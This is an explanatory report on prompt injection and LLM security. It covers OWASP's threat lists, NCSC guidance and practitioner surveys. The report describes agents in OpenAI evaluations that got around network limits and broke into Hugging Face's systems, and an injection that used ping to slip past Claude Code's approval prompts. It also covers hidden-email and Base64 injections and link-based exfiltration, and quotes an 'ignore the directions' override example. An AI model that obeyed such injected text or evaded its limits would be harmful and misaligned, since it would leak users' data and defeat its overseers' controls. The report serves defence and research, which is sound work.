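# What security professionals and developers know about threats to language models, and what they do about them

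## What the threats are, and what awareness and maturity mean

A large language model (LLM) is a model that learns from text and answers in text. In many products it can also call other software to search a mailbox, open a file or send a message. Since 2023 companies have built LLMs into customer service, office programs and programming tools, and their security staff and developers have had to learn about a class of attack that requires only plain sentences, not code. They can know about such an attack without having anything in place to stop it, so figures on knowledge do not measure protection, though the two are easily confused.

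### The email and the file

Suppose a company's support desk uses an AI agent, an LLM with tools and permissions that let it carry out steps by itself. The agent reads incoming mail, looks things up in the company's folders and sends replies. A customer writes about a late invoice. The message also contains an instruction to the agent, perhaps in text that the mail program does not display, to send the file of all customers and their prices to an outside address. The agent finds the file and sends it without anyone at the company clicking on anything.

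The case is fictional but plausible. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the list of LLM risks maintained by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a nearly identical one. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could have let attackers steal an organisation's data without any action by a user, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

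The sentence in the email is a prompt injection, which is input that makes an LLM act against its developer's intent. It is indirect because it arrived in content that the assistant was reading. If the customer had typed the same request into a chat window on the company's website, the injection would have been direct. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* explains that an injection can work even if it is hidden from people, as long as it reaches the model. OWASP's 2026 definition, which appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is broader than the everyday use of the term. It includes cases with no attacker, where a legitimate user's input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. Two survey respondents who both report seeing prompt injection may therefore mean quite different events.

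The loss of the price file is a disclosure of sensitive information, because confidential data left through an unauthorised channel. Infosecurity Magazine describes a more ordinary case as typical, in which users put passwords or personal records into a model by mistake and the data later appear in an answer. A manager who worries about "data leaks through AI" may therefore be thinking of staff who paste things into a chatbot, and may never have considered the mailbox as a risk.

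The assistant could send the file because it had excessive agency, a design fault that exists before any attack. An LLM system has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so that a mistaken or manipulated output does damage. OWASP's definition applies whatever went wrong in the model, so it would also cover a plain error that sent the same file to a wrong address.

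In OWASP's version of the story, the developer wanted only to read mail but chose a ready-made plugin that could also send it. This is a small example of supply-chain risk, the risk of using parts other people made, such as plugins, models and datasets. This plugin only has a function the developer did not need, but a malicious one could give the assistant an instruction itself, so the attacker would not need the email.

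Four names for one mishap may look like overkill, but they lead to different repairs, and usually to different people.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell the two apart

Attackers have long exploited systems that fail to separate data from commands. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Web applications had the same problem with SQL, the language of database queries. An attacker could type part of a command into a form field, and the database would execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance, with gaps for the data, and the database engine treats whatever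 fills the gaps as a value, even if it contains a command.

An LLM has no such gap. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on injection detectors, explains that the company's instructions, the clerk's question and the customer's email become one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the same layers of the network process all of it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals miss this, and argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed just as cleanly.

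Nobody simply forbids the model to follow instructions in the text it reads, because some of those instructions are legitimate. A customer who asks for a copy of an invoice is giving an instruction, and the assistant is there to act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, stresses that much of an agent's usefulness comes from following new instructions it finds along the way. Developers would need a dependable rule for which instructions the model should follow, and from whom.

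Developers can shift the odds. They can mark the email as data, or train the model to rank the company's instructions above anything it reads. How often models obey stray instructions varies a good deal. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied instructions that sit in real web pages and ran 5,200 controlled experiments on 13 models. Compliance reached up to 8% for smaller models reading plain text, and it fell when the page kept its structure. That is a long way from a model that obeys whatever it reads. It is no boundary either. If each hostile email had an 8% chance, independent of the others, thirty emails would give the attacker about a 92% chance of at least one success. (Real attempts are not independent, and 8% was the high end, so the sum only illustrates why a low failure rate comforts security people so little.)

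It is not known whether better models will fix this vulnerability. David C thinks there is a good chance that they never will in the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences inside the model. This is based on a long record of broken defences, going back to image classifiers, and not on a proof. The paper also acknowledges that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. False information would remain a threat even if models perfectly separated instructions from data. For example, an email might contain no instruction, only a false statement about where the customer's accountant receives mail, and the assistant would fill in the wrong address.

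In practice, this means assuming that strangers can get the model to misuse the company's authority, and limiting what the model can access. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, gives much the same advice in OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition.

### What each control would have done

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits or detects a harm. The usual controls vary widely in how well they work against the email.

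Least privilege (giving a component only the permissions its task requires) would have helped most. A plugin that can only read mail cannot send a file, and neither can an assistant whose mail login is read-only. David C cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should therefore not be able to browse the company's price list and send mail from its account, since the company would not let the stranger do that.

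If the desk needs automatic replies, the developer can split the job between two agents. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a version of this for the agent software OpenClaw. One agent reads the mail and has no privileged tools. It writes a summary in a fixed format, which the software validates, and a second agent that can send mail sees only that summary. The paper draws its attacks from a public challenge with 461,640 submissions, in which the attacker's email tries to make an assistant send a message or give away a budget. The split keeps the email from directly reaching the agent that can send mail, but a false address could presumably still get through in the summary.

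Ways for data to leave a system are also easy to miss. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the dangerous combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. In the attacks he describes, the address of a link carries the stolen data to the attacker's server, without any "send" function. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, a network test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how an injection could use ping to leak passwords for other services.

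If the system had required human approval, the clerk would have seen the file name and the strange address. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists sending external email among the actions that should require a person's approval. This works if the clerk reads the prompt and understands it. But people sometimes approve harmful requests by mistake, and it is risky to rely on the clerk's attention at the fiftieth prompt of the day.

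Filters can check the model's input or its output. An input filter looks for injections in the incoming mail. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, so counting the injections a filter catches doesn't show how many thefts it prevented. On the output side, a simple rule against sending attachments to addresses outside the customer's record would have stopped the file. The rule works even if the email has completely fooled the model, provided that every outgoing message passes through it.

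The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026), an American non-profit, recommends keeping an inventory of the data, systems and tools that AI platforms can access. An inventory would not have stopped anything by itself, but it would have shown that the support assistant could both open the price file and send mail. It matters most where a department has connected an assistant without telling the security team, known as shadow AI, because nobody applies the other controls to a system they don't know about.

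OWASP classes logging among the measures that limit damage but do not prevent it. With a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls, the company could at least have found out which file went where. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may expose them early.

Security testing would have meant sending such an email before the launch and checking whether the file was leaked. CIS wants AI systems included in plans for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Passing a test once proves little, since a model may refuse a request one day and comply with the same request the next.

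### From hearing of the threat to a tested control

Awareness means knowing that a threat exists, understanding how it works, and judging whether it applies to one's own system. Maturity is the degree to which controls are in place, applied consistently, tested and improved. Formal models grade it in levels. An organisation can be aware of a threat and still make little progress towards mature controls.

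| Step | In the email case | Studies that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the threat | The developer recognises the term "prompt injection" | Surveys of professionals |
| Can explain it | The developer can say why a customer's email steered the assistant | Interviews, experiments and exercises |
| Thinks it applies | The team sees that its own assistant reads text from outsiders | Interviews; survey questions about concern, more loosely |
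| Has a policy | A written rule forbids the assistant to send files outside | Surveys by governments, associations and industry |
| Has a control | The assistant's mail login is read-only | Surveys, on the respondent's word; maturity assessments that ask for evidence |
| Has tested the control | A tester sent a hostile email and the file stayed put | Penetration tests and scans; survey questions about testing, on the respondent's word |

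The table omits threat lists because they record which dangers experts rank highly but not what anyone has done about them. Incident records show where a control failed or was missing, but only at organisations that noticed the damage and reported it.

In practice, people can know of a threat without understanding it. The web security specialists whom David C met had heard of prompt injection but misunderstood it, and they would count as aware in a survey that covered only familiarity with the term. This is one practitioner's impression, and he gives no count. Someone who thinks prompt injection is the same kind of problem as SQL injection will probably look for a product that fixes it, buy a filter and consider the problem solved.

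A policy can miss the threat. CIS puts rules for employees' use of AI first among its recommendations. These rules are sensible, but in the email case no employee broke a rule or even did anything. The steps can also happen out of order. A team whose supplier shipped a read-only assistant may have a working control against an attack that nobody on the team has heard of.

The implementation gap is the difference between the share of people or organisations that recognise a threat and the share that have a control against it. If 80 of 100 firms name prompt injection as a risk and 30 restrict what their assistants can do, the gap is 50 percentage points. Both shares must come from the same group of respondents. If the 80% came from a poll of security chiefs and the 30% from a poll of developers, the difference would not measure the gap in either group.

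### Who answers, and about which attacks

The OWASP guide (2026) is written for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, who need to know different things. Application developers choose the plugin and its permissions, so they need to know that this class of flaw exists. According to David C, even experienced web developers often do not understand it well, and many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover it. Security staff, and whoever answers for the risk, need to know that some danger will remain whatever product they buy.

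Machine learning engineers, who train and adapt the models, have a different background. The part on predictive AI in the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) covers evasion (inputs that make a model misjudge), poisoned training data and attacks on privacy. The part on generative AI adds supply-chain attacks, prompt injection and the security of agents, according to the OECD's summary. An engineer could know the older material thoroughly without ever having asked what a mail plugin is allowed to do. Executives, who approve budgets and policies, can usually say whether a policy exists, but they are not a reliable source on whether the mail login is read-only.

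Survey questions about "AI threats" also mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. Sending a hostile email to a company's assistant is an attack on an AI system. If a criminal has an LLM write a convincing email to the clerk, the target is a person, and the permissions on the company's assistant make no difference. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 has separate areas for securing AI systems, thwarting attacks that use AI, and using AI in defence. A respondent who reports a rise in "AI-related attacks" may well mean better phishing, in which case the answer provides no information about the company's assistant.

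Some events fit neither description. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. The agents had used a shared service for software packages to get around the limits on their network access. As with the email, the defender still had to ask what the agent could reach.

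## Threat lists and official guidance, 2022 to 2026

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave prompt injection its name on 12 September 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT came out. It shared examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which he told GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then tried increasingly elaborate prompts that warned the model about such tricks.

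The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, and Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) opened with that comparison four days after the name appeared. On the same day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. This doubt seems to have spread less widely than the comparison, since David C was still meeting security professionals in 2025 who treated the two as similar.

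In Goodside's examples the attacker writes the input himself, but *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) put the instructions into material that the model fetches. One of its tests used a mock search engine built on GPT-4. The first instruction was in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, and a search for a meaningless code led to a second one, so an attacker could keep the text on the visited page short. Another test wrote the instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The model decoded the string and followed the instruction, though a filter looking for suspicious phrases would have found none. People who read the paper that spring already knew in outline how the email to the support desk would work.

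### Three editions of one list

Few people had read it, or any other work that covered the subject in one place. In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, was collecting papers and blog posts and summarising them with ChatGPT. He says in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he showed ChatGPT some entries from OWASP's list of web application flaws and asked it to draft a similar list for LLMs. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that he worked alone on this version 0.1 over one weekend, and that OWASP approved the project in May.

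OWASP (2023) called version 0.1 of its list a "straw man". The project had over 370 experts by version 0.5, somewhat more than 100 of them actively contributing, and nearly 500 experts and over 125 active contributors by version 1.1. They had written up 43 distinct threats and voted in several rounds to narrow them to ten. The ranking reflected informed opinion, and little other evidence was available in 2023.

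OWASP (2024) dates the first edition to 1 August 2023, its revision to 16 October 2023 and the "2025" edition to 18 November 2024, so the "2025" edition reflects what contributors thought in 2024. The 2026 edition came out at the beginning of August 2026. The table gives each entry's rank, with earlier names in brackets.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
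| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning (training data poisoning) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
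| Improper output handling (insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of OWASP's list, but its definition has changed. In 2023 OWASP described it as manipulation by an attacker and treated direct injection as another word for jailbreaking. The 2026 definition also covers legitimate users who cause the model to behave in unintended ways.

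Sensitive information disclosure jumped earlier, between the first two editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* linked that jump to the spread of AI in companies. Excessive agency rose in both revisions, from eighth place to sixth and then to third. Insecure plugin design is no longer a separate entry, but the concern behind it still appears elsewhere, as in OWASP's example of the mail plugin that could send messages as well as read them.

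Unbounded consumption has changed more erratically than any other entry. It began as denial of service, in which an attacker slows a system down with requests that take a lot of computation. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition added "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up a ruinous bill for the service's owner, though the service may keep running. By 2026 the entry also covered copying a model by querying it at length, which was part of what the 2023 list called model theft. The entry fell from fourth to tenth, then rose to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs involved.

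The 2023 edition listed overreliance, meaning people or systems that trust a model without oversight. The entry that replaced it, misinformation, focuses on the model's output, specifically false or unsupported statements credible enough to sway a person, an automated process or an agent. The change affects what to repair, because telling staff to be sceptical does not protect a process that runs without them.

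The 2025 edition added two entries about the parts of a system that surround the model. The first covers leaks of the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells the model its role, which users sometimes get the model to reveal. In 2026 OWASP widened this entry to all hidden context, including descriptions of tools and policies. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that outsiders can discover this material, so they should keep passwords out of it and never rely on it alone to enforce permissions. The second entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers systems that store documents as lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. If several customers share one store, an attacker may be able to infer information about another customer's documents even when the login works properly.

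Improper output handling fell furthest, from second place in 2023 to tenth. An application has this flaw if it passes the model's output to a browser, a database or a command line without checking it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer, the kind of channel that carried data out in the attacks Willison described. The lower rank is not evidence that developers have fixed the problem, because an entry can fall when others rise.

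The same applies to the smaller moves. Supply chain, poisoning, hidden context and vector weaknesses each fell one place in 2026, but the six entries that moved by no more than one place kept the same order relative to each other as in the 2025 edition. Supply chain's fall from third to fourth should therefore not be read as a judgement that supply chains have become safer.

### How the 2026 edition mixes votes and incidents

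For the 2026 edition, the project checked its vote against incident data. It gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, programs that sorted the records. ReversingLabs, a security company whose blog quotes Wilson, reports that 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson says this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use it in the decision.

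It weighs about a quarter. Cyber Security News gives the practitioners' vote a weight of 75%, which leaves 25% for the incidents. (The article is not error-free, since its table puts unbounded consumption tenth where OWASP has it sixth. But Invicti also describes the vote as the backbone of the ranking.)

To see how much depends on those weights, suppose risk A scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 2 in the incident data, while risk B scores 7 and 9.

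- Risk A: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0
- Risk B: 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.5

A comes out ahead. With equal weights, A would score 6.0 and B 8.0. The two tie when the vote counts for exactly 70%, so in this example a shift of just over five points in the weighting changes the ranking. A risk with full marks from the voters scores at least 7.5 on this scale, even if nobody ever records an incident, and one with full marks for recorded incidents but zero from the voters scores at most 2.5.

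Turning counts into scores also requires choosing a scale. If one risk has 1,000 incidents and another has 100, a proportional scale gives them 10 and 1. A logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold increase as an equal step, gives them 10 and 6.7. Both are defensible, but the logarithmic scale gives a risk with few records a much higher score.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure. Invicti notes that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. Voters may have rated it low because security professionals are used to thinking about attackers, and a model can get something wrong without an attacker being involved.

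Prompt injection diverged in the opposite direction. On incidents alone it would not have made the top ten.

### Why the record holds so few injections

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says that teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. This is plausible in principle, because attacks may rarely succeed even when the threat is serious enough to require strong defences.

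But OWASP's argument rests on how much effort teams make, which is a poor guide to whether a defence works. Companies also try hard to protect confidential data, yet for disclosure the vote and the incident record match. Defences against leaks may be worse, or defensive effort may not be what keeps injections out of the record. The explanation is also a little hard to reconcile with OWASP's own advice to assume that the model will eventually be fooled. The two are consistent if the model is fooled but the controls around it prevent the damage, leaving nothing to report, though a count of reported incidents cannot confirm this.

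Under-reporting would produce the same low number. Public vulnerability databases mainly hold flaws in products that many customers share. If an assistant that a company built for itself sends a price file to a stranger, there may be no product to list, and the company has little reason to disclose the incident. Under-reporting affects every risk, so it lowers injection's ranking only if it affects injection more than the others. It plausibly does, because a company learns of runaway usage when the bill arrives but may not notice an instruction hidden in an email unless someone kept logs.

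Misclassification is another problem. Injection often leads to disclosure, as it did in EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, and a classifier that gives each record a single label has to drop one of the two. OWASP has also changed its category definitions. In the draft of July 2023, version 0.5, OWASP (2023) defined insecure output handling as a type of prompt injection. By October, version 1.1 defined it as a failure to check what the model produces. The same incident could therefore have changed category without anyone learning anything new about it. Another 1,075 records had too little detail to classify, and they may not resemble the others.

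Finally, the voters may overestimate the danger of prompt injection. They had seen it at the top of the list since 2023, demonstrations of it are striking, and some voters work for companies that sell protection against it. But a voter who considers the worst possible outcome can reasonably rank a rare and ruinous attack first, in which case the vote and the count measure different things.

To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to count the attempts, the successes and the systems exposed. They could compare 1,000 well-protected assistants with 1,000 poorly protected ones that read the same sort of mail and receive similar numbers of hostile messages. If thieves succeeded 5 times in the first group and 50 times in the second (invented numbers again), the result would support OWASP's explanation. If they succeeded 5 times and 6 times, defences would explain very little.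 And if the investigators had examined the systems directly instead of relying on reports, so few thefts among the poorly protected assistants would suggest that the voters had overrated how often the attack happens.

Measuring under-reporting requires a different comparison. Ideally, investigators would examine a random sample of deployed systems and check how many of the incidents they found had reached a public database. An easier method is to compare two lists that different people compiled independently. Suppose one list has 60 injection incidents, the other has 50, and 10 appear on both. The second list then includes a sixth of the incidents on the first. If it also includes a sixth of all incidents, there were about 300, and the two lists together cover only 100 of them. In practice, press coverage puts the same spectacular cases on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes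 the estimate too low.

Misclassification would be the easiest to check. A few people could reread a random sample of the 6,639 records, note the cause and result separately, and publish how often they agreed with each other and with the classifiers. Because the categories overlap so much, they would probably find some injections filed under other categories, but it is unclear whether they would find enough to move injection into the top ten.

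OWASP may well be partly right about defences. But its explanation makes a low count consistent with ranking prompt injection first, and a high count would have supported that ranking just as well. Without figures on attempts, prompt injection's position at the top of the 2026 list rests on the vote, as it did in 2023.

### From filtering to limiting the damage

Official advice included limiting what a fooled model can do almost from the start. The documents therefore only loosely support the simplified history that is often given, in which the profession first tried to filter out hostile input and turned to limiting the model after learning that filters fail.

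In the July 2023 draft, OWASP listed limits on the model's privileges first and input validation to filter out malicious prompts second. By version 1.1, OWASP had dropped the filtering from its measures against injection and stated that no foolproof prevention exists within the LLM. It still listed privilege control first, and it recommended that applications get a user's approval before sending or deleting an email. It also told developers to treat the model as an untrusted user. Someone who followed that page in October 2023 would have been reasonably safe from the email about the late invoice.

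The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had given similar advice that August. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C imagined a bank assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether he is spending more this month, the assistant reads the transactions and sends his money to the attacker. David C advised designing the system so that its owner could live with the worst outcome the application's permissions allow. On the same day, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R suggested putting a rules-based layer over the model to block damaging actions even when someone prompts the model to take them.

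If anything, the 2025 edition of the list went backwards. OWASP was less definite about whether foolproof prevention exists, calling it unclear, and its first measure was to give the model specific instructions about its role and limits, which works only if the model follows them. chipkkang9's study notes on the edition, *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, list filtering third and least privilege fourth. The measures may not be in order of importance, but a developer in a hurry who took only the first would still have an assistant that could send the file.

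The advice in David C's post of December 2025 is therefore less new than its conclusion that prompt injection cannot be fixed. In 2023 he had written that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with the technology, while research continued. In the 2025 post he proposed to stop treating it as a form of code injection and to regard the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. OWASP had already used the term for indirect injection in 2023. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot do so when the deputy is an LLM.

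The possible damage from an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, so the designer should work out that worst case first. Safeguards that do not depend on an LLM should then limit what the system can do. Buyers should be wary of any product that is claimed to stop prompt injection, and look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk without removing it. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for an LLM. This advice is unusual in guidance on a popular technology, but it seems to follow from the rest of the argument.

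David C still accepts the historical part of the SQL comparison. People described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. But the web became safer because developers had a clean fix to adopt. In 2023, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, from the security vendor blog ThreatDown, put the comparison in its headline, although David C's post that August mentioned SQL injection only as an attack the profession knew how to solve. A developer who read only the headline would have formed roughly the misconception that David C set out to correct two years later.

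OWASP's 2026 wording is close to the NCSC's. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends, as the most effective approach, assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and designing the surrounding system to limit both what the model may do and where its outputs may go. The essential advice was already in print in 2023, but limited privileges were then one item among several. By 2026 the expectation that the model will fail had become the starting point of the design.

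### The list for agents, and who writes these documents

OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. One of its entries, memory and context poisoning, covers hostile material that an attacker plants in what an agent remembers and later relies on. The 2026 LLM list cross-references the agent list, and in June 2026 OWASP added a maturity framework for agents. The LLM list, which ranks excessive agency third, therefore reflects only part of the contributors' concern about agents.

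The contributors are volunteers, so their vote shows the opinion of people who care enough about LLM security to join a project on it, and leaves out developers who have never heard of prompt injection. Some contributors also have a commercial interest. Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros as leaders of the 2026 edition. Wilson is now chief AI and product officer at the security vendor Exabeam, and according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* page, Lambros is a director at Zenity, the company whose co-founder praised the finding on excessive agency. OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition together with a new sponsorship programme, and the announcement of the 2026 edition introduced four new industry sponsors.

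The ranking could still be right. Vendors see attacks on many customers, and some experts on the subject will naturally work for them. But a breakdown of the votes by employer would help. If people who run assistants and people who sell protection for them ranked the risks alike, the suspicion would be much weaker.

OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition within 48 hours and over 30,000 LinkedIn members. These figures are impressive but measure very little. Wilson may be right that the 2023 list was "a massive success in raising awareness", as he said in OWASP's 2024 announcement, but a download shows at most that someone has heard of the subject. Ten downloads may come from ten companies or from one marketing department. Download counts don't show whether anyone has acted on the guidance, for example by making a support assistant's mail login read-only.

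## Academic studies of what engineers know and do

Researchers were asking engineers about attacks on AI before OWASP published a list of them. Their early studies concern adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The standard examples are classifiers, such as programs that sort images or flag fraud. An attacker can poison a classifier's training data, evade it with a misleading input, copy it by querying it many times (model stealing) or work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Engineers told the researchers why they had done nothing about these attacks. Some of their reasons don't hold for an assistant that reads email from strangers, which can also be attacked through a sentence hidden in a message.

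### The baseline before ChatGPT

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations. The researchers, all at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each organisation, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to the business. Five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

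The paper is inconsistent about its main result, the number of organisations that lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The introduction gives 25 of 28, while the findings give 22 of 25 because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction seems to have counted those three as lacking tools. Either way, the share is close to nine in ten. Only three organisations said they secured these systems at all. If calling AI security important counts as recognising the threat, the implementation gap among the 25 that answered was 88 percentage points.

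If anything, the sample should have made the industry look better prepared than it was, because ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, none were start-ups, and all had fairly mature machine learning projects.

The interviewers also asked each organisation to pick the one attack that would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning and six picked model stealing. The interviewers suspected that poisoning came first because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users within a day, and one financial company did mention Tay. Nobody picked the supply chain or flaws in software dependencies, although OWASP's contributors ranked supply-chain risk fifth three years later. The organisations may still have worried about these risks, because each could pick only one attack, and a risk that all of them considered second worst would also have received no picks.

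Naming a threat is easier than explaining it. To see how practitioners pictured attacks, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, had 15 of them draw their systems. The participants worked at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. The researchers designed the task so that participants would first draw the steps from raw data to a working model and then add attacks and defences, and only afterwards did the interviewers describe specific attacks. Some participants marked threats on their drawings, but at least one marked none. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but explains that they took place remotely because of COVID-19, so the date is probably wrong.)

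Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked. Many confused such attacks with ordinary break-ins. One participant at a healthcare company thought that an evasion attacker would have to know "which keys we use". Another thought that someone who wanted to poison the company's model would first have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the poison would arrive in data that users upload. A third heard "backdoor", which here means a hidden trigger in a trained model, and thought of malicious Python modules. At the support desk, the same mistake would be to think that an attacker has to break into the mailbox, when anyone can write to it.

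The participants' habit of thinking about ordinary security also had some value. Many of them described whole workflows, sometimes with several models and the software around them, while academic papers mostly study a model in isolation. An engineer who looks at the surrounding software is well placed to notice that an assistant can send files, and limiting an assistant to a read-only mail login is ordinary access control. Participants who suggested access control when asked about evasion had misunderstood the attack, but they had a decent instinct for defending the systems that came a few years later.

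Participants' self-reported knowledge was not a reliable guide to what they understood. One participant who said they knew a lot about adversarial machine learning seemed to think that poisoning was specific to neural networks. Another, who claimed no knowledge of security, correctly described how someone could steal a model by sending in 100,000 images, collecting the results and building a model from them.

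### What fifteen interviews can and cannot count

A questionnaire would probably have missed the participant who worried about keys, because a tick beside "evasion" doesn't show what the person ticking it has in mind. Interviews are good for learning how people reason, what they mean by a word and what obstacles they face. They also uncover most common views. If one engineer in ten holds some belief, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen interviewees holds it (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

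Four of the 15 participants saw attacks on machine learning as someone else's responsibility, but a study this small gives only a rough idea of how common that belief is. If the participants were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 55% of all practitioners.

Bieringer and colleagues did not use a random sample either. They found participants through start-up databases and their own networks, and two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments. They heard no new topics after eight interviews, which suggests that they had covered the main ideas among people like these, but people at a large bank might have raised others. Some participants said afterwards that taking part had made them more aware of the attacks, so the interviews also changed what the researchers were measuring.

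Questionnaires can reach more people. One of the first was in *I never thought about securing my machine learning systems* (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021), which scored practitioners' awareness of security and privacy. Later papers give different numbers of participants. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives 83, and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives 72. Both report that awareness was low. The score combined machine learning security with conventional security and privacy, so a low result doesn't show which of these areas practitioners knew little about.

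Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about machine learning security. 82% said they knew machine learning, 34.5% security and 28.7% machine learning security. These figures may be too high. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers, and nine people they approached declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the subject or did not think it relevant to their area.

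About 17% of respondents said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked what had happened, a question many surveys omit, only five respondents (3.6% of the whole sample) described something that the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Others in the 17% described data breaches, botnets or criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and some gave no details.

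The researchers also included a fake threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so they were not just agreeing with everything. But some reported high concern about it, so in any survey, a few of the people who worry about a named AI threat may be reacting to the description alone.

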